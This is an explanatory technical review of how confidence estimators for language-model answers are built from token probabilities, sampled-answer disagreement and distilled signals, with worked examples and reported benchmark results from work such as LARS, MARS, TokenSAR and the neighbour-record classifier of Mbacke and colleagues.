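# Training confidence estimators for language models from token probabilities and distilled knowledge signals

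## What a confidence estimator predicts and what it is given

A confidence estimator is a model trained to estimate the probability that a language model's answer to a question is correct. It is usually much smaller than the model that wrote the answer, called the source model. It takes in the question, the answer and sometimes a record of how the source model produced the answer, and it outputs a number from 0 to 1. People build estimators because language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones. With a reliable estimate, a program could show the answers that are likely to be correct and withhold the others.

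The source model already computes a probability for each token it writes. This probability measures how likely the token is to come next, not how likely the resulting claim is to be true. Most work on estimators is about how to estimate the probability that a claim is true from these token probabilities.

### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose someone asks, "What is the capital of Australia?" The network processes the question and computes one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can take any value, so a function known as the softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

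p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j))

Here z(i) is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. For example, if the logits were 4 for "Canberra", 3 for "Sydney" and 1 for "Melbourne", with all others too low to matter, the probabilities would be 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. The program running the model then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next token. Each token's probability is therefore conditional on the question and all the tokens already written.

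Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the whole string. The product of many small numbers is tiny, so programs add logarithms instead, which is why papers use log-probabilities. If the source model writes "Canberra" (log-probability −0.35) and then ends its answer with probability 0.95 (log-probability −0.05), the string has a log-probability of −0.40, or a probability of 0.67. The answer "The capital of Australia is Canberra" makes the same claim but would have a different probability, because more tokens enter the product.

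### Three quantities that share a name

Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) remark in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* that researchers have reached no clear consensus on what they should quantify. At least three quantities are called confidence. The first is the probability that a particular answer is correct. The second is the success rate on the question, which is the share of correct answers the source model would give if asked it repeatedly. The third is firmness, which is how strongly the source model favours a single answer, whatever that answer is. Researchers usually measure firmness by how much the model's answers vary when the question is repeated.

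The capital of Australia shows how these come apart. The counts below are invented.

| Answers over 100 tries | Answer shown to the user | Correct? | Success rate | Firmness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 Canberra, 26 Sydney, 4 Melbourne | Canberra | yes | 0.70 | moderate |
| 70 Canberra, 26 Sydney, 4 Melbourne | Sydney | no | 0.70 | moderate |
| 2 Canberra, 98 Sydney | Sydney | no | 0.02 | high |

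If the model that mostly answers "Canberra" happens to give a user "Sydney", the user has a wrong answer to a question the model gets right 70% of the time. A score computed from the question alone would be the same for this answer as for a correct one. *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines the task so that the score can and should depend on the specific response as well as the prompt. The model that answers "Sydney" 98 times in 100 has presumably absorbed a common misconception, and asking it again would not reveal the error.

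The success rate is the average probability of correctness over the source model's possible answers, weighted by how likely the model is to give each one. If the model gives the correct answer with probability 0.70 and two wrong answers with probabilities 0.26 and 0.04, the success rate is 0.70 × 1 + 0.26 × 0 + 0.04 × 0 = 0.70. An estimator that is given only the question can at best learn this average.

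Mbacke and colleagues argue for the probability of correctness as the quantity to aim at, and define it as

η(q, r) = P(Y = 1 | Q = q, R = r)

where q is the question, r the response and Y the correctness label, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Their reason is practical. Many existing scores only tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, which is enough for setting a cut-off by trial and error. A true probability also supports decisions about costs. If a right answer is worth 1 to a business and a wrong one costs it 4, it should show an answer only when the confidence exceeds 0.8.

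Canberra either is the capital or it isn't, so a probability strictly between 0 and 1 reflects information the estimator lacks. Mbacke and colleagues point out that a classifier trained with a suitable loss (one that is lowest when the stated probabilities are the true ones) has as its ideal output P(Y = 1 | X = x), where x stands for the features it receives. This is the share of correct answers among all cases with the same features. Two estimators with different inputs can therefore give the same answer different probabilities, and both can be right on average.

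### Text, log-probabilities, hidden states

Liu and colleagues classify the possible inputs as black box, grey box or white box, according to how much of the source model is visible.

With text-only (black-box) access, the estimator gets the question and the source model's answer. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (Ulmer, 2024) develops an auxiliary model that predicts confidence from the source model's input and output text alone. Mbacke and colleagues look up similar past questions and give their classifier a record of whether the source model got those right. Anyone with text access can also ask the same question many times and compare the answers, though this means paying for extra calls. Liu and colleagues feed the question and answer into a different, open model and use its internal activations as features. These activations may well help predict correctness, but they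 don't directly show how the source model arrived at its answer.

Text with log-probabilities (grey box) adds the probability of each written token, as in the previous example, and the close alternatives where the provider returns them. Liu and colleagues also use the entropy at each token, which measures how evenly the probability spreads over the vocabulary. Calculating entropy exactly requires the full distribution, so it can only be approximated when a commercial interface returns just a handful of alternatives.

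In the white-box setting, the estimator is given the source model's hidden states, which are the activation vectors the model computes while processing the question and answer. The estimator is usually a probe, a small classifier trained on these vectors. This requires running the source model locally or having some other access to its internals, which in practice means using a model with public weights.

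Log-probabilities from commercial models used to be easy to get. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes a setting that returned the log-probability of every output token and a few of the most likely alternatives at each position. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* describes the same feature on the cloud platform Vertex AI, which returned up to 20 alternatives per token.

By late 2026 much of this was no longer available. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September as its most capable model, does not support log-probabilities, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). For the rest of the GPT-6 family, support depends on reasoning, the working-out that a model writes before its answer. Under the migration rules in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the log-probability settings from any request whose reasoning effort is not "none". GPT-6.1 Sol and Astra do not offer the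 "none" setting. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, which implies that they return log-probabilities when they answer without reasoning, though OpenAI does not state this outright. These rules may change soon, since the sample request in OpenAI's *Create a model response* already names a model called gpt-6.2-astra.

Documented support for log-probabilities also does not always work in practice. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one developer reported getting the log-probability of the chosen token from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, but the last three returned a server error when the developer requested two or more alternatives. A later post reports that GPT-5.4 had begun to return 20 alternatives, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

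For Google, there is less evidence, and it comes from users. J_Kvt reports in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that those two models returned no log-probabilities, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. A reply in the thread confirms that the 3.x models no longer provide them and says this is intended. Posters in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* report that log-probability requests to previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had worked until that day, then failed with a "not supported" error. One adds that 2.5 had also stopped returning them, which conflicts with J_Kvt's experience.

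So an estimator that needs token probabilities cannot run on GPT-6 Astra, and researchers who want one must use open models or commercial models with reasoning switched off. Reasoning would be a problem even if the probabilities were available, because a token's probability is conditional on all the text before it, including the reasoning. If the reasoning concludes that the answer is Sydney, the token "Sydney" will probably get a probability close to 1 in the final answer. Any uncertainty was in which line of reasoning the source model happened to write, and recovering it would require sampling many of them.

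### Distillation

Some good signals of confidence take a lot of computation. For example, one can ask the source model the same question twenty times and measure how far the answers agree, but generating twenty answers is too slow to do for every query. Distillation is the standard way to avoid this. One runs the slow procedure (the teacher) on a large batch of questions, records the number it gives for each, and trains a faster model (the student) to output the same number from the question and perhaps a single answer. After training, the student runs without the teacher.

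Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean named distillation in their 2015 paper *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, where they trained a small network to match the full output probabilities of a larger one. For confidence estimation, the teacher can also be a sampling procedure. Because the teacher supplies the target, the training questions don't need correctness labels, which saves a lot of work when labeling requires human experts.

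The drawback is that the student learns whichever quantity the teacher measures. A teacher that counts agreement among sampled answers measures firmness. It gives a high score to the model that answers "Sydney" 98 times in 100, and a perfect student would reproduce that score even though the answer is wrong. Whether such a distilled signal measures the source model's knowledge depends on assumptions about both the teacher and the student.

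### Two measures

Nearly every experiment on estimators uses two measures, AUROC and ECE. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. ECE, the expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and the share of correct answers, taken over groups of answers with similar confidence. The best possible ECE is 0.

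ECE and AUROC measure separate abilities. Mbacke and colleagues describe a classifier that always outputs the same number, the overall share of correct answers. It is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0, but it cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, so its AUROC is 0.5.

### Early work

Confidence estimation is older than large language models. In 2004, John Blatz and colleagues, in *Confidence Estimation for Machine Translation*, studied how to predict whether a Chinese-to-English machine translation was correct, both for whole sentences and for single words. It is not obvious what makes a translation correct, so they had to propose several definitions of the label before they could train anything to predict it. Later work faced the same difficulty.

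Question answering offers a cleaner label, at least when the answers are short. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020), Amita Kamath, Robin Jia and Percy Liang studied systems that may decline to answer. They took a model trained on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on a mixture of SQuAD and other datasets. Its softmax probabilities were too high on the unfamiliar questions, so they trained a separate classifier to predict its errors from those probabilities and simple features such as answer length. The classifier's training data included some questions from outside SQuAD. When required to be 80% accurate, the system could answer 56% of the questions using the classifier and 48% using the model's own probabilities. The classifier is already a confidence estimator in the modern sense, though the source model picked its answers out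 of a given passage rather than writing them.

In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2021), Zhengbao Jiang and colleagues tested three models that generate text: T5, BART and GPT-2. They found that the probabilities the models gave to their answers did not match how often the answers were right. Further training of the models improved the match, and so did adjusting the probabilities afterwards.

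## Scores and simple classifiers built on token probabilities

An answer of ten tokens has ten token probabilities, which an estimator must combine into one number. The simplest way is a fixed formula, which needs no training data. The alternative is to train a classifier on answers marked right or wrong. The formulas are still used because many of these classifiers take their outputs as inputs, and because an average of log-probabilities can sometimes do as well as a trained estimator.

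### From many probabilities to one score

Let s be an answer with L tokens and x the question. The probability of the whole string, or sequence probability, is then:

P(s | x) = Π p(s(l) | x, s(<l))

Here s(l) is the l-th token, s(<l) stands for all the tokens before it, and the product runs from l = 1 to L. No factor exceeds 1, so the product shrinks as the answer gets longer, even if the source model was nearly certain of every token. The length-normalised form corrects for this by taking the L-th root:

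P_norm(s | x) = P(s | x)^(1/L)

This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and its logarithm is the average log-probability per token.

Sequence probability and its length-normalised version can rank the same answers in opposite order. Suppose one answer has four tokens with probabilities 0.40, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.99, and another has a single token with probability 0.60. The four-token answer has a sequence probability of 0.388, so it ranks below the one-token answer. Length normalisation raises its score to 0.789 and leaves the other at 0.60, so it then ranks above.

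The right order depends on what the 0.40 token was. If it was the first fragment of a surname, the next three fragments may merely complete the spelling. Their high probabilities are then no evidence that the name is correct, and 0.789 is too high. If it was an opening "The", where the model could just as well have written "It", the low probability is harmless and the product is too low. Both formulas treat these cases alike because neither takes the words into account.

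Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Cascades*, found both biases when FLAN-T5 Base, a small Google model, translated French into English. The translations with the lowest sequence probabilities were mostly the long ones. When they used the average log-probability instead, the short ones scored lowest. The longest translations often repeated a phrase over and over, and a length penalty caught some of these, but the sum of log-probabilities penalised length far too much.

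A natural repair is to give the important tokens more weight. Two scoring functions from 2024 do this: MARS, by Bakman and colleagues, and TokenSAR, by Duan and colleagues. Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues (2024), in *Do Not Design, Learn*, write both in a common form:

P_w(s | x) = Π p(s(l) | x, s(<l))^w(l)

The weight w(l) depends on the question and the whole answer. Setting every weight to 1/L gives the length-normalised score. If the surname fragment with probability 0.40 had a weight of 0.7 and the other three tokens 0.1 each, the score would be 0.525, and the four-token answer would again score below the one-token answer. TokenSAR derives its weights using a model that compares sentence meanings. MARS uses a model built to evaluate answers to questions, and weights whole phrases rather than single tokens.

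The weights help somewhat. Yaldiz and colleagues compared the formulas on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and NaturalQA, using five open models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 to 13 billion parameters. TokenSAR had a higher AUROC than length normalisation in all ten comparisons, by between 0.016 and 0.073. MARS was better than length normalisation in eight comparisons and worse in the other two, both on Llama 2 13B. Even so, the highest AUROC for any of the three formulas was 0.799, for MARS on TriviaQA with Llama 3 8B, and most were between 0.6 and 0.75.

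### What the formulas leave out

Yaldiz and colleagues illustrate a problem with multiplying token probabilities. Asked for the tallest building in the world, the source model in their example answers that it "might be Burj Khalifa with its lovely sight". Both "might" and "Burj Khalifa" may have high probabilities, and both then raise the score, even though a more probable "might" means the model was more inclined to hedge. The remark about the lovely sight can lower the score even though it is irrelevant to the question. Its tokens could well be improbable, since the model might have added any number of other remarks or none. Weighting the tokens can reduce the remark's influence, but no choice of positive weights makes a probable "might" lower the score.

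The formulas also assume that a probability of 0.8 means the same thing for every kind of answer. Yaldiz and colleagues tested this by sorting Llama 2 7B's answers to TriviaQA questions by type. The model was about as accurate on dates as on people's names, but it gave the date tokens higher probabilities. A fixed cut-off would therefore accept too many wrong dates or reject too many correct names. MARS and TokenSAR have the same problem because they use the same token probabilities. They also depend on auxiliary language tools that may not exist for smaller languages.

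A model also splits the probability of one answer among different wordings, such as "Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Canberra". The probability of a single wording can therefore be low even when the total probability of the answer is high.

One remedy is to sample several answers, group those with the same meaning, and add up the length-normalised probabilities in each group. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) takes this method from earlier work and gives the example of a question about whose servant Launcelot Gobbo is in Shakespeare. Suppose three samples have normalised scores of 0.6 for "Shylock", 0.5 for "Shylock in Merchant of Venice" and 0.4 for "Jessica". The groups total 1.1 and 0.4, and dividing by the overall sum of 1.5 gives Shylock a confidence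 of 0.73. This fixes the wording problem, but the source model has to write several answers instead of one, which removes much of the appeal of token probabilities.

Yaldiz and colleagues concluded that a formula covering all these cases would be too hard to design by hand, so they trained a small transformer, LARS, to do the scoring.

### Does a higher log-probability mean a better chance of being right?

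Any use of these scores assumes that likelier answers are more often correct. Zenn and Geiping (2026) tested this assumption directly in *When are likely answers right?*, using open models of up to about 8 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families. They used six benchmarks and eight decoding methods, which are procedures for choosing the next token from the model's probabilities. They found that whether the assumption holds depends on which answers one compares.

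Across different questions from the same benchmark, answers that a model gives higher probability are usually more often correct. This link was strongest on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, and weaker but generally still positive on science questions, medical questions, coding tasks and the broad knowledge test MMLU. The choice of decoding method made little difference.

The exception was IFEval, a benchmark that tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer. For base models, which have been trained on text but not yet trained to follow instructions, the correlation on IFEval was negative and often large, so more probable outputs were less likely to comply. Zenn and Geiping suggest that the base models may have seen few examples of instruction-following, or may be unable to distinguish a likely text from a likely text that breaks the formatting rules. After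 post-training, the correlation became slightly positive.

These correlations are stronger than the relationship for individual answers. Zenn and Geiping sorted the answers by log-probability into ten bins of equal size, averaged within each bin, and correlated the averages. On MATH500, one model came close to a perfect correlation. Averaging removes most of the noise from individual answers, so a near-perfect correlation can occur even when the AUROC is well below 1. Some of the correlation may also come from length, because hard problems tend to need long solutions, and long solutions have low sequence probabilities whatever their quality.

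Log-probability is much less useful for comparing several answers to the same question. Zenn and Geiping drew 32 answers to each prompt and correlated log-probability with correctness within each set. The correlations were spread evenly around zero, and the average was positive only on MATH500. When they took a vote among the sampled answers, counting every vote equally usually beat weighting the votes by probability. An estimator trained on log-probability may therefore learn how often the model gets a question right more than whether a particular answer is correct. In the example of Australia's capital, it would help to flag the question as risky, but it might not help much in choosing between "Canberra" and "Sydney".

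Log-probability was more strongly linked to correctness where the model was more accurate. Across models, methods and benchmarks, the correlation between accuracy and the strength of this link was 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for post-trained ones. Log-probability therefore tends to be less informative on tasks where a model makes more mistakes, which are the tasks where people most want a warning.

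Zenn and Geiping found that changing the decoding settings to produce more probable text did not reliably make the text more accurate. A cut-off tuned under one setting may therefore be wrong under another.

### Classifiers on summaries of the probabilities

A trained classifier can correct for some of this, because it learns from labelled examples how often answers with a given pattern of probabilities were correct. Simple classifiers need a fixed number of inputs, but answers vary in length, so researchers usually summarise the token probabilities with a few statistics.

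Gupta and colleagues used quantiles of the token probabilities. The minimum is the 0-quantile and the median is the 0.5-quantile. For the four-token answer with probabilities 0.40, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.99, the minimum is 0.40 and the median is 0.99, so a classifier that receives both can detect one low-probability token among high-probability ones, which an average would hide. In the French translations, the minimum identified repetitions and unknown characters, which had low probabilities. The 0.8-quantile identified short outputs, because FLAN-T5's uncertainty was highest on its first few tokens and a short output contains few others. No single quantile worked well on every dataset, so they trained a small neural network on many quantiles, together with the sum and the average of the log-probabilities. The network did poorly in many cases when its input was instead the raw list of probabilities,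 padded with zeros to a common length.

To save money, a cascade has a small model answer first and uses a rule to decide whether to defer the question to a larger, more expensive one. For tasks with right and wrong answers, the network's training label was 1 when the large model was right and the small one wrong, and 0 otherwise. The network's output therefore estimates whether deferring would correct the small model's answer. A low output doesn't mean that the small model's answer is right, because the label is also 0 when both models are wrong.

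Gupta and colleagues scored each rule by its average accuracy as the share of deferred questions rises from none to all. On TriviaQA, with FLAN-T5 Base deferring to FLAN-T5 Large, the learned rule scored 0.097. Random deferral scored 0.084, the average log-probability 0.087, and the best of the three quantiles they tried 0.088. The sum of log-probabilities scored 0.073, worse than random. These differences are small, and both models were nearly always wrong on TriviaQA. The gap was larger on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where the learned rule scored 0.711, against 0.627 for the sum and 0.644 for random deferral. On questions in Swahili, however, the sum beat the learned rule, 0.170 to 0.163.

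Quevedo, Rivas and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Model Generation*, got by with four numbers. They also took the probabilities from a different place. Instead of asking the source model, they ran its finished answer through a second language model, the evaluator, and recorded the probability that the evaluator would have given each token. Write p(i) for the evaluator's probability of the i-th token of the answer, top(i) for the highest probability it gave to any token at that position, and low(i) for the lowest. The features are:

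- the minimum of p(i) over the answer
- the average of p(i)
- the maximum of top(i) − p(i), which is large if the source model wrote something that the evaluator found much less likely than its own first choice
- the minimum of top(i) − low(i)

The lowest probability in a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens is practically zero, so the last feature is close to the smallest value of top(i). It is low when, at some position in the answer, the evaluator gave no token a high probability. Quevedo and colleagues fed the four numbers to a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability, and to a neural network with two hidden layers.

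Quevedo and colleagues trained the network on 10% of HaluEval, a collection of correct and hallucinated texts, and tested it on the rest. It reached 98% accuracy on summaries with GPT-J as the evaluator, and 95% on question answering with BART, a much smaller model. These results look too good, because accuracy on summaries rose to 99% when the evaluator wasn't given the source document, and nobody can tell whether a summary is faithful without its source. The researchers suspect that the way the dataset was generated left a pattern in the probabilities. If so, the classifier had probably learned to recognise how the hallucinated texts were written rather than whether they were false.

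The paper's other results support this reading. Accuracy was at most 66% on HaluEval's dialogue task. It was 81% on HaluEval's general user queries, but only about a fifth of those examples were hallucinations, and the classifier found almost none of them. On True-False, a set of plain statements about cities, animals and similar topics, the method did worse than the baseline. Quevedo and colleagues take this as evidence that hidden states contain information that token probabilities lack.

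Using an outside model as the evaluator didn't seem to hurt. On sentences that GPT-J wrote in the HELM benchmark, features from GPT-J's own probabilities scored 0.808 and those from Llama 2 7B scored 0.855, on a measure of precision and recall where 1 is perfect. An outside evaluator helps when a provider hides the source model's log-probabilities. But the features then depend on how probable the sentence is under the evaluator, so a classifier built on them may predict errors well without measuring anything about the source model's knowledge.

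### Token features from several answers

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested token features on more recent models. They started from a weakness in semantic entropy, a score that groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how evenly they spread over the groups. If all ten samples have the same meaning, the score is zero, even if they are all wrong. Among the questions on which the models hallucinated, the share whose samples all fell into one group ranged from 39% on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, to 99% on a set of made-up financial texts.

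Token probabilities might still reveal some doubt in these cases. Pawar and colleagues define a score called TopK that needs no labels:

U(x) = (1/N) Σ H(i) + Var(m(i))

The sum runs over N sampled answers. H(i) is the average entropy per token in the i-th answer, computed from the few alternatives that the provider returns, and m(i) is the answer's average log-probability. The first term is high when the model spread probability over several alternative tokens within its answers. The second term is high when some answers were much more probable than others. Because the score pools all the samples, it applies to the question rather than to any one answer.

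When all the samples agreed, wrong answers had a higher median TopK score than right ones on six of the seven datasets. But the scores overlapped considerably, with between 21% and 56% of these wrong answers, depending on the dataset, scoring below the median for right ones. If a model repeats the same error with high probability every time, the error shows up in neither sample disagreement nor token probabilities.

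Pawar and colleagues then trained two kinds of logistic regression on a wider set of token features, such as quantiles, gaps between the two most probable tokens, changes in confidence over the answer, and answer length. The "Gated" version uses semantic entropy when the samples fall into several groups and the token classifier when they all fall into one. The "Stacked" version gives the classifier both semantic and token features for every question. They compared these with TopK, several variants of semantic entropy, and CoCoA, a formula that multiplies an answer's negative log-probability by its average difference in meaning from the other samples.

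Over 26 combinations of model and dataset, Stacked had or shared the best AUROC in 11, CoCoA in seven, TopK in five, Gated in three and the semantic scores in one. The best Stacked variant was within 0.05 of the top AUROC in 20 combinations. That makes Stacked a reasonable default for someone with labels, but its lead is thin. Stacked had three variants and TopK had one, so Stacked had more chances to get the best score. Each dataset had between 30 and 200 questions, and on every dataset the best method's confidence interval overlapped with that of at least one other method.

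The trained classifiers had the least advantage on GPT-5.4, the newest model Pawar and colleagues tested. Methods without training labels led or tied on six of its seven datasets. GPT-5.4 also returned only one token per position, without alternatives, which makes every H(i) zero and leaves TopK with only the variance between answers. TopK still reached 0.745 on SQuAD, compared with 0.678 for the best Stacked variant. Alternatives matter for some questions. On a test of financial and legal knowledge, where a wrong answer might differ from the right one only in the year, going from one returned token to three raised TopK from 0.621 to 0.721. The same change made no difference to Stacked on SQuAD. Its most useful feature there was answer length, perhaps only because correct answers in SQuAD are short. A classifier that relies on length would probably fail on a task where correct answers are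 long, and they did not test any classifier on a dataset other than the one it was trained on.

### Adding the source model's record on similar questions

The methods so far use only the current question and the answers to it. Mbacke and colleagues add the source model's past performance. They argue that any responsible user tests a language model on labelled questions before deploying it, so the labels already exist, but most confidence scores don't use them.

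They divide the labelled questions into a training set and a reference set. An embedding model turns each question into a vector, so that similar questions get vectors pointing in similar directions. For a new question, the program finds the 20 nearest questions in the reference set and makes two lists, one recording whether the source model got each question right and the other how similar each is to the new question. It appends the mean and standard deviation of both lists, for a total of 44 numbers. If the source model answered 16 of the 20 neighbours correctly, the mean of the first list is 0.8, which is a crude estimate of its chance of answering the new question correctly.

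The classifier takes these 44 numbers and any available confidence scores as input. Mbacke and colleagues used the source model's stated confidence, obtained by asking it how likely its answer is to be correct, and four measures of disagreement among 20 further answers, including semantic entropy. They didn't use token probabilities. An average log-probability could be added as another feature, but the method works without one, so it could in principle run on models that return only text, such as GPT-6 Astra.

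They train two classifiers to minimise the cross-entropy loss

−y log f − (1 − y) log(1 − f)

where y is the correctness label and f the classifier's output. One is a logistic regression with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. The other is a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees and can pick up interactions, for instance that the neighbours' record matters more when the neighbours are close. The procedure keeps whichever has the higher AUROC. A last step called temperature scaling divides the classifier's logit by a constant fitted on held-out data. This makes the confidences more or less extreme without changing their order.

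The source models were three sizes of GPT-4.1, with a smaller test on Llama 4 Maverick. The datasets were CommonsenseQA and SciQ, which are multiple choice, and Natural Questions and SimpleQA, which ask for short factual answers. For the largest GPT-4.1, the AUROC values were:

| Dataset | Stated confidence | Best disagreement score | Classifier without disagreement scores | Full classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
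| CommonsenseQA | 0.743 | 0.645 | 0.747 | 0.770 |
| Natural Questions | 0.715 | 0.709 | 0.735 | 0.774 |
| SciQ | 0.895 | 0.653 | 0.894 | 0.911 |
| SimpleQA | 0.632 | 0.769 | 0.667 | 0.782 |

The full classifier beat each individual score in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and GPT-4.1 size, and lost by 0.004 in the twelfth. With the classifier, the user doesn't need to know in advance which score suits the task. Stated confidence did much better than disagreement on SciQ and much worse on SimpleQA, and the classifier was near or above the better of the two on both datasets.

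It is less clear how much of this improvement comes from the neighbours. The fourth column of the table shows a version that leaves out the 20 extra answers and uses only stated confidence and the neighbours' record. Over all 12 combinations, this version differed from stated confidence alone by between −0.001 and +0.035. So the past record helps only slightly, and on SimpleQA most of the improvement evidently comes from sampling. Mbacke and colleagues did not test a version with the disagreement scores but without the neighbours, which would show whether the record adds anything once the samples are included.

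Calibration improved more. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.325, compared with 0.040 for the full classifier. Applying temperature scaling to the stated confidence, which requires fitting only one number, achieves most of this calibration improvement. It had a lower ECE than the full classifier in five of the 12 combinations and tied in one. On Natural Questions, it reduced GPT-4.1's ECE from 0.322 to 0.016, compared with 0.029 for the full classifier. Temperature scaling can't improve the AUROC because it doesn't change the order of the answers.

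Two details make the reported results look slightly better than a user should expect. For Llama 4 Maverick on SciQ, Mbacke and colleagues report 0.857 for their method and 0.853 for stated confidence. In their detailed results, the logistic regression scores 0.817 and the random forest 0.842, both below stated confidence. The 0.857 apparently comes from picking the better classifier separately in each of five runs. They also compare their method with APRICOT, Ulmer and colleagues' auxiliary text model, and report AUROC values for it between 0.41 and 0.54, about the level of guessing. They ran APRICOT with its default settings, and its ECE on SciQ was above 0.9, so its confidences were nearly the reverse of the actual accuracy. That looks more like a failed training run than a fair measure of what such a model can do.

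Mbacke and colleagues aim to judge a particular answer, but most of their features describe the question. They compute the disagreement scores from the 20 extra answers, excluding the one they are judging, and the neighbours' record depends only on the question. Only the stated confidence would change if the source model had given a different answer. This does little harm in their experiments, because they always judge the answer the model produces by picking the most probable token at each step. A product that samples its answers at random would sometimes show users an unusual one, and the classifier would then have little information about that answer besides the model's stated confidence.

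Mbacke and colleagues acknowledge that each task needs its own classifier and that the reference set must be large enough to contain questions similar to the new one. Neither limit is a serious obstacle for a company that gets the same sort of question every day, but a general assistant may find that the 20 nearest questions have little to do with the new one.

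## A small transformer that reads the question, the answer and the token probabilities

The classifiers described so far treat an answer as a list of numbers. LARS (Learnable Response Scoring), a small transformer that Yaldiz and colleagues trained to replace the fixed formulas, also uses the text. It takes the question, every token of the answer and each token's probability, and outputs a single score for the answer.

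### Training

Each training example has four parts: a question, an answer, the list of the answer's token probabilities, and a correctness label. For the question about Australia's capital, two examples might be:

| Question | Answer | Token probabilities | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra | 0.705 | 1 |
| What is the capital of Australia? | Sydney | 0.260 | 0 |

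Yaldiz and colleagues built such a collection from about 13,000 training questions per dataset from TriviaQA and NaturalQA. The source model answered each question six times, and the six included the answer it gives when it picks the most probable token at every step. Removing duplicates left about 60,000 question-answer pairs. GPT-3.5 Turbo then marked each answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer. A human evaluator checked these marks and found 96% of them correct, so LARS learns from some wrong labels.

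Training on several answers per question is useful because some will be right and others wrong. A network that learned only which questions are hard would give "Canberra" and "Sydney" the same score as answers to "What is the capital of Australia?", and the training loss would penalise it for that.

The network is RoBERTa-base, a transformer with 125 million parameters pretrained on ordinary text. It processes the whole input at once rather than generating text, so its representation of each token can depend on the tokens after it as well as those before. Yaldiz and colleagues added a layer that outputs one logit and trained the network on the correctness labels with the cross-entropy loss. They stopped after five passes through the data because the network began to overfit with more.

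Training took about four hours on one graphics processor, and preparing the labels for one dataset and source model took about 30 hours. Most of the experiments used a separate LARS model for each combination of dataset and source model. Preparing the labels therefore takes most of the time, and it also requires questions with known answers.

### Turning a probability into a vector

A transformer represents each token as a vector of numbers, 768 of them in RoBERTa-base. A probability is a single number, so it must be converted into a vector of the same length before the network can process it alongside the words.

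Yaldiz and colleagues first divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins, with boundaries at quantiles of the token probabilities in the training data, so that each bin contains about the same number of tokens. Equal-width bins would work badly if the source model were nearly certain of most tokens, because most tokens would then fall in the top bin.

They then give each bin its own block of positions in the vector. With eight bins, each block has 768/8 = 96 positions. Suppose the first three bins end at 0.35, 0.62 and 0.81 (these boundaries are invented). "Canberra", with probability 0.705, falls in the third bin, so its vector has ones in positions 193 to 288 and zeros elsewhere. "Sydney", with probability 0.260, falls in the first bin, so its ones are in positions 1 to 96.

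Next they divide the vector by a constant to make its length similar to that of the word vectors. A vector with 96 ones has length √96, or about 9.8. If a typical word vector had length 1.4, dividing by 7 would make the lengths match, and each 1 would become about 0.14.

Finally, they place each probability vector after its token. For the four-token surname from earlier, with probabilities 0.40, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.99, the input would be the question, the first fragment, the vector for 0.40, the second fragment, the vector for 0.99, and so on. The network can then learn to give less weight to the probabilities of a name's later fragments, and to lower the score for an answer containing "might" even when that token was probable.

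This encoding discards differences between probabilities in the same bin, so 0.63 and 0.80 would get the same vector in the example. The blocks also don't overlap, so the vectors for neighbouring bins are as far apart as those for the lowest and highest bins. The network therefore has to learn the order of the bins from the labels.

Yaldiz and colleagues kept the probability vectors fixed during training. Letting them change, or starting from random vectors, gave worse and less stable results. Of the bin counts they tried, eight generally worked best. With too few bins, very different probabilities are grouped together, and with too many, the network may fit small fluctuations that don't matter.

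Adding the probability vector to the vector of its token instead halves the space the answer takes up, but it was less accurate than placing the vector after the token. The paper gives the average difference as 0.15 points when LARS scores a single answer. That can't mean 0.15 on the 0-to-1 AUROC scale, because LARS was usually only about 0.1 ahead of the fixed formulas, and the additive version still beat them.

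### Results on factual questions

Yaldiz and colleagues tested LARS on about 9,000 TriviaQA questions that they had not used for training. The table compares its AUROC with those of the length-normalised score, the best of the three fixed formulas, and the best existing method that compares five sampled answers.

| Source model | Length-normalised score | Best formula | Best method using five samples | LARS |
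|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.697 | 0.751 | 0.812 | 0.851 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.748 | 0.799 | 0.853 | 0.872 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.722 | 0.747 | 0.820 | 0.844 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.628 | 0.688 | 0.766 | 0.819 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.655 | 0.728 | 0.817 | 0.846 |

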